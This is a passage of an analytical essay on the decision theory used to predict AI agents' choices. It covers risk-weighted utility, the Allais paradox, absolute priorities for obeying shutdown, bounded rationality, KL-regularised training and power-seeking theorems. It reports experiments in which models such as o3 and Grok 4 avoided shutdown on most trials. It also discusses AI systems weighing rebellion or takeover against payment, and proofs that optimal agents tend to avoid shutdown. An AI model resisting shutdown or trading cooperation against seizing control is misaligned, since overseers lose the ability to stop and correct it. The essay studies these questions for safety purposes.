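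Thorstad doubts that this drawback is worth accepting, because he thinks the evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe is weak. In an experiment he discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by other researchers, three leading models complied every time when the instructions also explained how to comply. Thorstad adds that an agent can prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop when asked, much as his dog drops food on command.

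These results come from testing 2025 models on one harmless task, so they are weak evidence about later agents in either direction. Thornley also intends POST as a safeguard for agents whose other training has failed, including training to obey such requests. It can serve as one only if developers can instil it more reliably than obedience. Thornley expects they can, because POST is a simple condition and the length of a run is easy to observe. Cullen and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

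## Risk-weighted utility and absolute priorities

Thornley's neutral agents violate independence. So do many people, in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. You choose first between lotteries L1 and L2, and then between L3 and L4:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
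| L2 | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| L4 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose L1 over L2 because they don't want to risk a sure million. They then choose L4 over L3, because a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance and the prize is five times larger. But the two lotteries in each pair pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so under independence those tickets should make no difference. On tickets 1 to 11, L1 is identical to L3, and L2 to L4. An agent that prefers L1 to L2 should therefore also prefer L3 to L4.

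No utilities can make both popular choices fit expected utility theory. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring L1 to L2 requires

u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1), so 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

Preferring L4 to L3 requires

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.89u(0) + 0.11u(1), so 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

These two results contradict each other.

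### Weighting each step up

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the popular choices with a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. It builds on a way of calculating ordinary expected utility that starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by its probability. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of a bet with an even chance of losing 100 or winning 200. The agent is certain to get at least −100 and has a 0.5 chance of getting 300 more, so the bet is worth −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50. A risk-averse agent gives the extra 300 less weight than its probability. If it squares the probability, the bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so the agent declines.

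In general, list the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. The risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(Pᵢ) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)],

where the sum runs from the second outcome to the last, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk function r turns each probability into a weight, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out that r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility, while r(p) = √p describes an agent that seeks risk.

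Suppose r(p) = p², and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 1.5. The agent then makes both popular choices:

| Lottery | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 | 0.985 |
| L3 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.012 |
| L4 | 0.10² × 1.5 | 0.015 |

An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose L2, which it would value at 1.04. The risk-weighted agent chooses differently because a percentage point of probability matters more to it near certainty. Lowering the chance of a million from 100% to 99% reduces the gamble's value to it by about 0.02, nearly ten times as much as lowering the chance from 11% to 10%.

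The same risk function changes what the overnight agent does. At a 20% crash risk, the expected utility maximiser that valued a short report at 0.75 carried on. A risk-weighted agent with the same utilities values carrying on at 0.8² = 0.64, so it sends the short report immediately.

### What a forecaster keeps

One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of doing that well or better, and a higher chance for at least one outcome. If r is always increasing, a risk-weighted agent never prefers a dominated lottery, because every weight in its calculation depends on one of those chances. Buchak accepts this limit on what a rational agent may prefer.

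Suppose the overnight agent prefers a full report to a short one, and a short one to none. If it carries on working and then sends the short report, it has an 80% chance of delivering that report. If it sends the short report now, it is certain to deliver it. A forecaster can therefore rule out sending the short report later without knowing the agent's utilities or its attitude to risk. But neither sending the short report now nor carrying on for a full report dominates the other, so the forecaster can't predict which of those the agent will choose.

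Forecasts from past choices are less reliable under risk-weighted utility. An agent that satisfied the four conditions and carried on at a 20% crash risk but not at 30% had to prefer a 50% chance of a short report to a 30% chance of a full one. Suppose instead that the agent has a risk function r that rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.3 as p goes from 0 to 0.7, and then more steeply to 1. If the short report has a utility of 0.4, the agent makes the same two past choices, because carrying on scores 0.53 at the lower risk and 0.3 at the higher. But it now takes the 30% chance of a full report, which scores 0.129, over the 50% chance of a short one, which scores 0.086. According to *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019), two agents with the same probabilities and utilities can disagree about what a gamble is worth. A forecaster therefore has to estimate r as well.

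### Abandoned plans and unwanted information

A risk-weighted agent may also plan to do one thing and then do another. Suppose it is choosing between L1 and L2, and the organiser will first reveal whether the winning ticket is among tickets 12 to 100. If it is, the agent gets $1 million either way. If it isn't, the agent must choose between a sure million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Before the announcement, planning to take the sure million scores 1 and planning to gamble scores 0.985, so the agent plans to take the million. But if it reaches the choice, the gamble scores (10/11)² × 1.5 = 1.24 and the sure million still scores 1, so it gambles.

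The outcome depends on how the agent treats its own future choices. A naive agent adopts the plan it likes best now, without considering whether it will follow it. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and takes them as given. A resolute agent sticks to its plan. The sophisticated agent knows that it will end up with L2, so it would pay to lock in the $1 million beforehand. If its utility rises linearly between $0 and $1 million, it would pay up to $14,900 for this commitment, which the resolute agent doesn't need to buy.

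The same problem can lead an agent to refuse free information. Suppose the overnight agent can run a free check on the server before deciding whether to carry on. Half the time the result is good, and the chance that the server survives rises from 80% to 88%. Otherwise, it falls to 72%. After a good result the agent would carry on, since 0.88² = 0.77 is more than 0.75, and after a bad one it would send the short report. Running the check therefore gives it a 6% chance of no report, a 50% chance of a short one and a 44% chance of a full one. This lottery scores

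0.94² × 0.75 + 0.44² × 0.25 = 0.711.

Sending the short report without checking scores 0.75, so a sophisticated agent refuses the check.

| Type of agent | Allais choice with an announcement | Free server check |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to take the million, then gambles | May run it, then carries on after a good result |
| Sophisticated | Pays to lock in the million | Refuses it and sends the short report |
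| Resolute | Takes the million | Can run it and still send the short report |

Buchak described cases like this in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010). They arise when the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the benefit of evidence that isn't misleading. In the server case, a good result would mislead the agent 12% of the time.

An expected utility maximiser that is sure it will update its probabilities correctly never has a reason to refuse free information. It can choose the best action after each result, which on average is at least as good as choosing one action in advance. In the server case, the check raises its expected utility from 0.8 to 0.815. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, calls the general result the value of information theorem. If an agent doesn't satisfy independence, a forecaster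 can't assume that it will look at a free server log, or ask its user a question, just because the answer might be useful.

### Whether such agents are rational

*Risk and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Buchak's book of the same name, lists three responses to the Allais choices. One can reject expected utility theory, call the choices irrational, or redescribe the outcomes. Buchak rejects the theory. Redescribing the outcomes might mean counting getting nothing after turning down a sure million as worse than getting nothing in L4. Expected utility theory then fits both choices, but independence rules out less.

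One argument for her theory is that expected utility theory gives a strange account of ordinary caution. It has to explain risk aversion about money with a curved utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites a theorem by Matthew Rabin which strongly suggests that such curvature can't fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. For example, an agent whose utility for w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w) would risk $10 on a coin toss to win $12, which seems reasonable, but would refuse to risk $70 for any prize. A risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² and a utility of 1 per dollar accepts a coin toss at any stakes if the prize is more than three times the possible loss.

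The main argument against the theory is a money pump. In one version from *Money-Pump Arguments*, a coin toss decides whether the agent holds L2 or L3. After the toss, the agent would pay a little to swap L2 for L1, or L3 for L4. But before the toss, the agent has a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, whether or not it will make the swaps. An agent that foresees paying for the swaps will pay a smaller fee at the start to avoid them, even though it could refuse every offer and pay nothing.

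A resolute agent can escape this pump, though Gustafsson considers such resolve irrational. The popularity of the Allais choices is weak evidence for either side. *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2023) reports that most people choose consistently with expected utility theory when the lotteries are laid out in columns, as in the table of tickets. Some people may make the popular choices only because they haven't noticed what the lotteries have in common.

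Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that refusing evidence, which also looks like a fault, can be commendable if Buchak's kind of risk avoidance is rational. This doesn't settle whether to give up the intuition that refusing evidence is a fault or the intuition that such risk avoidance is rational. The money pump is the stronger objection, because the agent pays and, by its own standards, gains nothing. Like other money pumps, though, it is little help in predicting agents that never meet a trader who would exploit them.

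A more practical difficulty is that the agent's other risks affect its choices. The agent with r(p) = p² declined a bet with an even chance of losing 100 or winning 200. Suppose it already faces a separate coin toss on which it will win or lose 1,000. Without the bet, its position scores −500. With the bet, it has equal chances of −1,100, −800, 900 and 1,200, which score −487.5, so it accepts. Critics of Buchak argued that real choices always involve such background risks, and that her theory may not support the popular Allais choices once they are included. Buchak answered them in *Replies to Commentators* (2017), but a forecaster still has to know what other risks the agent faces.

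### Training agents to avoid risk

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. They hope that a system with bad goals would then prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky attempt to seize control. They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, with utility 1 − e^(−αw) for wealth w. An agent with this utility function satisfies all four conditions, so it can be very cautious about resources without violating independence.

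Suppose an AI system believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would otherwise leave it with nothing. If it is certain that people will pay it for cooperating, the payment it requires depends heavily on the type of risk aversion:

| Agent | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | More than half of what it could seize |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p², utility proportional to resources | More than a quarter of what it could seize |
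| Constant absolute risk aversion, α = 0.01 per dollar | About $70 |

If the system thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay, the last figure rises to about $394, and the risk-weighted agent wants 96% of what it could seize. Thornley and MacAskill also prefer constant absolute risk aversion because, under it, background risks don't affect the agent's choices. Trainers can therefore tell which choice to reward without knowing how much wealth the system thinks it has.

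The proposal works only if the system considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion, and a very powerful system may not. An agent that is too risk-averse would also be a problem, because it would rather steal $10 with near certainty than cooperate for a larger payment that might not arrive.

Developers can't safely train a system on real opportunities to take over, so caution learned from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then gave it choices with astronomically large prizes, where one option stood for cooperating and another for rebelling. The model chose the cooperative option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% after training with the most successful methods.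 It still failed to choose the cooperative option in almost a third of cases, so the training would offer little protection against a catastrophe.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead described the desired character in first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models to behave as if those statements were always in their instructions. On the standard test, two Gemma models became almost as cautious as models that actually had the statements in their instructions, while two Qwen models improved much less. But when the researchers changed the format of the decisions, the best Qwen versions chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on examples.

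The most informative test used gambles close to the point of indifference. With α = 0.01, an agent should take an even chance of $100 over a sure $37, but not over a sure $39. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question of this type. It had apparently learned to avoid risk in general rather than to apply the utility function. As an unintended side effect, all four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

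Other developers already use training objectives that violate independence. One such objective, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst outcomes. If these are the worst 10%, it is a risk-weighted utility in which r stays at zero until p reaches 0.9 and then rises to 1. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a single model whose caution about harmful answers a user can adjust. Forecasters can't assume that models are cautious by default. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models are closer to risk neutrality, except for recent Claude Opus models.

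### Absolute priorities

An agent violates continuity if no amount of a lesser good can make up for any loss of a greater one. Decision theorists call such preferences lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order. The agent has a list of utility functions in order of priority. It compares plans by their expected value on the first function, and uses the second only to break exact ties.

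Suppose the overnight agent's first priority is to obey any shutdown instruction, and its second is to write as many pages as possible. It prefers obeying and writing 30 pages to obeying and writing 10, and it prefers both to disobeying. But it would rather obey and write 10 pages for certain than accept any chance of disobeying, however small, in return for 30 pages. Of the four conditions, it violates only continuity.

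Anyone who knows these priorities can make firm predictions without knowing how much the agent values a page. If one plan carries a lower chance of disobedience than another, the agent will prefer it, even if the other plan offers 30 million extra pages.

However, exact ties are rare when the agent is uncertain. If writing the report has a one-in-a-billion chance of making the agent miss a shutdown signal, and doing nothing has a slightly smaller chance, the agent does nothing. The pages it could write would almost never affect its choices, and the forecaster would have to know its probability estimates to many decimal places.

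An obvious repair is to have the agent ignore small differences in risk, but this can give it cyclic preferences. Suppose it ignores differences below one percentage point and chooses between these plans:

| Plan | Chance of disobeying | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 10 |
| Y | 0.6% | 20 |
| Z | 1.2% | 30 |

The agent prefers Y to X and Z to Y, because each offers more pages than the last and the difference in risk is too small to count. But it prefers X to Z, because the difference in risk between those two is large enough to count. Treating every risk below 1% as zero would remove the cycle, but an agent that took ten separate risks of 0.9% would have an almost 9% chance of disobeying at least once.

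*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that a safe assistant needs absolute priorities. In its model, an AI assistant serves a person who may tell it to shut down. If the assistant's utility is the value of its task plus a fixed value for running or stopping, it will often have a reason to prevent or cause its shutdown. Making the second value depend on the person's instruction helps, because the assistant then gains by obeying. But a valuable enough task could still outweigh a finite gain, and disobeying would then be consistent with expected utility theory. The paper therefore makes obedience infinitely more important than the task. It suggests that developers' instructions could take priority over users' requests in the same way.

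This conclusion follows if the assistant must never trade any chance of disobedience for a better result. Finite values are enough for the weaker requirement that no result can justify guaranteed disobedience. Suppose task results are worth between 0 and 100, and obeying is worth 1,000,000. The assistant would then meet the weaker requirement, and it would accept at most an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of disobedience, even for the best possible result. A company might well prefer this assistant because it would still get some work done.

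The company could not use a finite record of choices to tell the two assistants apart. However often the first assistant had put obedience ahead of its task, a large enough finite value for obedience would explain every recorded choice. The assistants would choose differently only when the probabilities were smaller, or the stakes larger, than in any choice on record.

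## What limited computation does to the conditions

An agent with risk-weighted or lexicographic preferences still has to work out which plan it likes best, and that takes time. The economist Herbert Simon studied agents that save time by satisficing. A satisficer sets an aspiration level in advance and stops deliberating when it finds an option that meets that level, even though a better one may exist.

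Suppose the overnight agent has twenty drafts and must send one. Each draft's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The agent learns a draft's quality only by reading it, and each reading deducts 0.8 points from its result. If the best draft so far scores r, reading one more improves the best score by (10 − r)²/20 on average. This is more than 0.8 only when r is below 6, so the agent does best to send the first draft that scores at least 6, or the best of the twenty if none does. It then averages about 6 points after deductions. Reading three drafts and sending the best would average 5.1, and reading all twenty would deduct 16 points, more than any draft can score.

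To an observer, this rule can look like an inconsistent preference. Suppose drafts A, B and C all score above 6, so the agent sends whichever comes first. It sends A on a night when A comes before B, B when B comes before C, and C when C comes before A. An observer who records only which two drafts were available and which one was sent will see a cycle, although the agent would always rather send the better draft. If the observer also knew the aspiration level, the scores and the order, they could predict every choice.

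### Judging the program instead of the choice

Russell and Subramanian (1995) thought that Simon's work described real agents well but gave no general account of how a bounded agent should decide. Their own standard, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, is bounded optimality. A program is boundedly optimal for a particular machine and the range of situations it will face if no other program the machine can run has higher expected utility across those situations. Expected utility theory then applies to the choice of program, and the program's own choices need to be consistent only where consistency is worth the computing time.

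A designer might start with a program that would find the best action given unlimited time, then stop it early. Russell and Subramanian suspected, but did not prove, that such programs may be a poor starting point. If so, a forecaster can't treat a bounded agent as a maximiser with a little noise added.

The cost of thinking can also lead an agent to violate independence. Gu and Chan (2024), in *Complexity Aversion*, model an investor who subtracts a cost from a plan's expected utility when the plan has more distinct outcomes to consider. In their example, the economy is in one of three equally likely states. Suppose that a plan with three different payoffs costs 1 to think through, and a plan with a single payoff costs nothing. Plan H pays 3, 1 and 0 in the three states:

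| Plan | Payoffs | Average | Average minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1, 3, 4 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| G | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half F, half H | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half G, half H | 2.5, 1.5, 1 | 1.67 | 0.67 |

The investor prefers G to F, but prefers the mixture containing F to the mixture containing G, because H evens out F's payoffs.

Bounded optimality is a natural ideal for trained agents, since developers also fix a network first and then search for parameters that perform well on average. The search may not find the best program, and Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out that boundedly optimal agents are hard to design in general. Even the best program may behave badly in rare situations. If a chance to disable the off switch arises in one run out of a million, and utilities range from 0 to 1, a program that always handles it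 wrongly loses at most a millionth of a point on average, so a program that makes this mistake but runs slightly faster could well be optimal.

### Which utility functions a fast program can maximise

*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) shows that for many utility functions, no fast program can choose consistently. In its model, an agent makes n decisions together, such as which version of each of n assets to hold, and an outcome is a list of n numbers.

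Camara calls an agent's choices rational if they maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function. They are tractable if a program can make them in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the menu's description. The main theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, or roughly that there are problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but not find quickly. Suppose also that the agent treats all the decisions alike, as an investor does who doesn't care which asset a dollar came from. Its choices can then be both rational and tractable only if its utility function is additively separable:

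u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ).

An agent with such a function can make each decision without looking at the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. An investor who cares only about total income would have to be risk-neutral, because a curved function of the total doesn't split into a sum.

The proof shows how to use a consistent agent to solve a problem that computer scientists believe is hard. Suppose the overnight agent can switch each of 100 server settings on or off. One of 300 equally likely faults will occur. Each fault has two settings associated with it, and the report survives if at least one of them is right. For example, it survives fault 1 if setting 4 is on or setting 9 is off. If a surviving report has utility 1 and a lost one 0, the agent maximises expected utility by guarding against as many faults as possible, which is the problem MAX 2-SAT. A polynomial-time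 program that found the best settings for every such list of faults would prove that P = NP. Camara constructs similar menus for every symmetric utility function that is not additively separable.

The theorem is about the worst case. A program might find the best choice within a minute on 99% of menus and need a year for the rest. Camara replies in *Tractable Choice* that an agent could sensibly give up after a minute, but would then fall short of the standard definition, which requires maximising expected utility on every menu. A forecaster can tolerate a 1% error rate, so hard cases that rare would do little harm to predictions.

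Nobody had publicly settled whether P = NP by late November 2026, though most computer scientists believe the two are different (Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, 2026). Another of Camara's assumptions, which supported a more general theorem about agents that don't treat all decisions alike, has already failed. In one of Camara's examples, a person decides where to live and what to buy. Snow boots are more useful in Chicago than in Los Angeles, but their value doesn't depend on how much gasoline the person buys. The person can therefore work out the best purchases for each city separately and then compare the cities. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing.

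Camara uses a graph to measure how many links between decisions such an agent can handle. The graph joins two decisions whenever the utility function can't separate them, and its Hadwiger number is the size of the largest fully connected graph one can get by deleting points and merging neighbours. Camara proved that choices can be both rational and tractable only if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The proof assumed a strengthened version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic have since refuted the hypothesis, and the strengthened version fails with it. Aaronson still gives P ≠ NP a probability of 96%.

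A weaker result still rules out utility functions whose Hadwiger number grows as fast as some power of n. It assumes only that NP problems remain hard for polynomial-time programs that get a limited amount of help prepared in advance.

### When an agent does better by breaking the conditions

An agent whose real goal isn't separable can still choose consistently by adopting a separable utility function instead, but it may do much worse by its real goal. Suppose someone will draw a number from 1 to 100. For each number from 1 to 98, the agent chooses between a ticket that pays 1 if that number comes up and a ticket that pays 1 if 99 or 100 comes up. Its goal is to maximise the expected square root of its total winnings.

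An agent that considers each choice separately always takes the ticket with two chances of winning, so it ends up with 98 tickets on the same two numbers. Its expected score is 0.02 × √98 = 0.198. With one such ticket and 97 tickets on separate numbers, it would have a 99% chance of winning exactly 1, for an expected score of 0.99. In a version with 10,000 numbers and 9,998 choices, choosing separately achieves 2% of the best possible score.

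A greedy algorithm avoids this. It goes through the choices in order and picks the option that adds the most, given its earlier picks and assuming that later choices will add nothing. In the 98-choice example, it first takes a ticket that covers both 99 and 100. A second such ticket would add only 0.008, while a ticket on a new number adds 0.01, so it picks a new number each time after that and achieves the best score. Camara proves that the greedy algorithm always gets at least half the best score if the goal has diminishing returns and never falls when payoffs rise. For many such goals, including the square root of total winnings, no rational and tractable method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best score as the number of decisions grows. This result doesn't depend on the refuted hypothesis.

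The greedy agent violates continuity because it gives each decision absolute priority over later ones. It can do better still by also working out a bracketing agent's choices and taking whichever set of choices scores higher. But then no single utility function fits its choices from different menus. An observer might conclude that this agent is confused when it is pursuing its goal quite effectively.

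Camara's theorem therefore supports the prediction that if a bounded agent makes many decisions and its choices are consistent, it is mostly splitting them into separate parts. Suppose an agent books cloud servers for 50 jobs, and one provider fails on 1% of nights and another on 2%. An agent that considers each job separately will put all 50 with the more reliable provider, so there is a 1% chance that every job fails. Dividing the jobs between the providers would reduce that chance to 0.02% if they fail independently.

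People often split decisions in this way. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classifies 68% to 78% of its experimental subjects as narrow bracketers and 6% to 13% as considering their decisions together. Computational hardness is unlikely to fully explain this, since laboratory tasks are usually small enough for a computer to search completely.

The prediction also doesn't apply to any particular menu. Camara notes that a program can store the best answers to any finite list of menus, so developers could train an agent thoroughly on the bookings it is most likely to make. Or the agent could use an approximate method that takes shared risks into account. A forecaster needs to know something about the program to tell which of these it does.

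### Consistency in the long run

The laws of probability require an agent to give logically equivalent statements the same probability, but discovering that two statements are equivalent may take a long computation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes that we can't expect a bounded reasoner's estimates to obey those laws. Beliefs therefore need a weaker standard as much as choices do, one that would require bounded agents only to become consistent eventually.

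Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a replacement called logical induction. It models the agent as a market in mathematical statements that sets new prices every day. A share pays $1 if its statement turns out to be true, and its price is the agent's probability for the statement. The traders are all the programs that run in polynomial time. The agent is a logical inductor if none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

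If the agent kept pricing one statement at 30 cents and an equivalent one at 50 cents, a trader that recognised such pairs could buy the cheaper share, sell the more expensive one and gain 20 cents each time. A logical inductor must therefore learn to close these gaps, and in the limit its beliefs obey the laws of probability. It also learns sensible probabilities for facts it can't compute. If no fast program can predict the distant decimal digits of π, the inductor's probability that any one of them is 7 approaches 10%.

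Oesterheld and colleagues apply a similar idea to choices. Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it gets.
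- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing its recommendations, and in those tests the hypothesis falls short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.8 and delivers 0.6 loses 0.2 whenever it wins, so it soon can't afford to bid so high. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances that give it more chances to bid, but the total allowance per round shrinks toward zero. The auction takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses themselves.

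Suppose sending the short report earns 0.75 every night, while carrying on earns 1 if the server survives and 0 if it crashes. The risk of a crash is the usual 20%. An agent that tests both strategies will eventually average at least 0.8. It also learns to avoid paying a trader when it could walk away for free, and to prefer a certain 0.6 to bets that pay 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1, as long as it can't predict those digits.

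The theory also handles a problem that perfect reasoners cannot solve. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option and 0 if it would not. An agent that knew the value of both options would know which one it was about to choose, and would then have a reason to choose the other. An inductive agent learns to choose the option that pays 0.5.

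These guarantees hold only in the limit, so they don't help predict early choices. If the problems an agent faces don't depend on its earlier choices, its first million choices could all be the worst available and it could still satisfy the criterion. The criterion therefore doesn't exclude any finite record of choices. Logical induction has the same limitation, and *ARCHES* points out that the theory provides no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need. A forecaster can't tell how close an agent is to the limit.

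The guarantees also allow rare mistakes later on. An inductive agent could choose badly on its 1st, 10th and 100th decisions, and at every later power of ten, which would make seven mistakes in a million decisions. Seven mistakes hardly matter in routine reports, but one could matter a great deal if the decision was whether to accept being switched off. The criterion covers only the reward from the current decision, so it gives no reason to expect the agent to gather resources for later.

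### Choice at an information cost

To predict a single early choice, a forecaster needs a rule that applies from the start. One such rule makes it costly for an agent to depart from its habits. Let π₀(a) be the probability of action a under the base policy, and u(a) the utility of that action. The agent chooses probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σ π(a) · u(a) − β · Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/π₀(a)).

The sum on the left is expected utility. The sum on the right, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent departs from its base policy, and β is the price of each unit of departure. The solution is

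π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(u(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any other choice of π, the agent's score falls short of the maximum by β times the divergence of π from this solution.

Developers often train language models on this objective. The utility is the reward, an action is a complete response, and the base policy is the model before reward training. The penalty makes the model less likely to learn strange responses that happen to score well.

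Suppose the base odds are 9 to 1 against an action, which has a utility advantage of 1 over the alternative. The formula multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(1/β):

| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 |

The base policy matters most when the difference in utility is small compared with β. The overnight maximiser valued carrying on at 0.8 and sending the short report at 0.75. If its base odds were 9 to 1 against carrying on and β was 0.2, it would carry on with probability 0.12. In that case a forecaster would learn more from the base policy than from the utilities. When β is low, differences in utility matter more. An action with a base probability of one in a million and a utility advantage of 1 stays very rare at β = 0.2, but at β = 0.05 its probability is 0.998.

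If every action has the same base probability, the formula reduces to Boltzmann rationality, a common model of human choice in machine learning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that some researchers justify it as a model of agents that spend energy finding the best option. They object that people make systematic errors as well as random ones. A base policy can represent some of those errors as habits, but an observer who doesn't know the base policy could explain any behaviour as a habit, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. For a trained model, developers can avoid this problem by measuring the base policy before reward training. They also know the reward and β, so they can check the formula's predictions.

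Current training departs from the formula in several ways. Some developers use a very small penalty or none at all, especially for maths and coding tasks where a program can check the answers. With no penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the actions with the highest reward, whatever the base policy was.

Training also stops before it reaches the optimum, and the model learns only from actions it tries. If an action has a base probability of one in a million and the model produces 100,000 responses, the model has about a 90% chance of never trying the action. The action could then remain rare even at β = 0.05, where the formula gives it a probability of 0.998.

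Some developers periodically replace the base policy with the newly trained model, which makes the penalty weaker than it looks. At β = 0.5, three full rounds of training would raise the probability in the table's example from 0.10 to 0.45, then 0.86, then 0.98. Others rescale the rewards separately for each task, so the same β can permit much larger changes on one task than on another.

The formula also treats each situation separately, but a network uses the same parameters in all of them. A model highly rewarded for continuing one kind of task may become more likely to continue tasks that its developers never scored. For those tasks, a forecaster has no reward to put into the formula.

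## Counting arguments for seeking options and resources

A forecaster who knows nothing about an agent's goal can still list the goals it might have and count how many would lead it to do the same thing. Omohundro and Bostrom used this idea informally to predict that most agents would protect themselves and gather resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a precise version for agents that always act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended it to many agents that do not act optimally, so the forecast might hold even for agents that satisfy few of the rationality conditions.

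### The result for optimal agents

Turner and colleagues model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent's current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible over time. Shutdown is a terminal state, so an agent that enters it stays there forever.

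The power of a state s is

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onward, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. E averages over possible reward functions. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

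Suppose the reward of each state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A terminal state then has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward the state has. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in either, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of the two rewards. If it can choose among nine such states, its power is 0.9.

These figures depend on how one draws the reward functions. If every likely reward function favours shutdown, shutdown has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore count reward functions instead of averaging over them. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. Under certain symmetry conditions, if one action gives the agent all the options that another does, apart from a change of labels, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the reassignments as the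 second. By a related result, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will tend not to end up in any particular terminal state, including shutdown, if it could settle somewhere else.

This result concerns only where agents end up. Turner and colleagues give an example in which passing through the most powerful state is a detour for most reward functions. They also assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, but few trained agents find one in a complicated environment.

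### Six goals for Pac-Man

To show that optimality isn't needed, Turner and Tadepalli simplify the video game Pac-Man to three outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost eats him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the utilities of the three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

| Eaten by the ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Eaten |
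| 10 | 0 | 5 | Eaten |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
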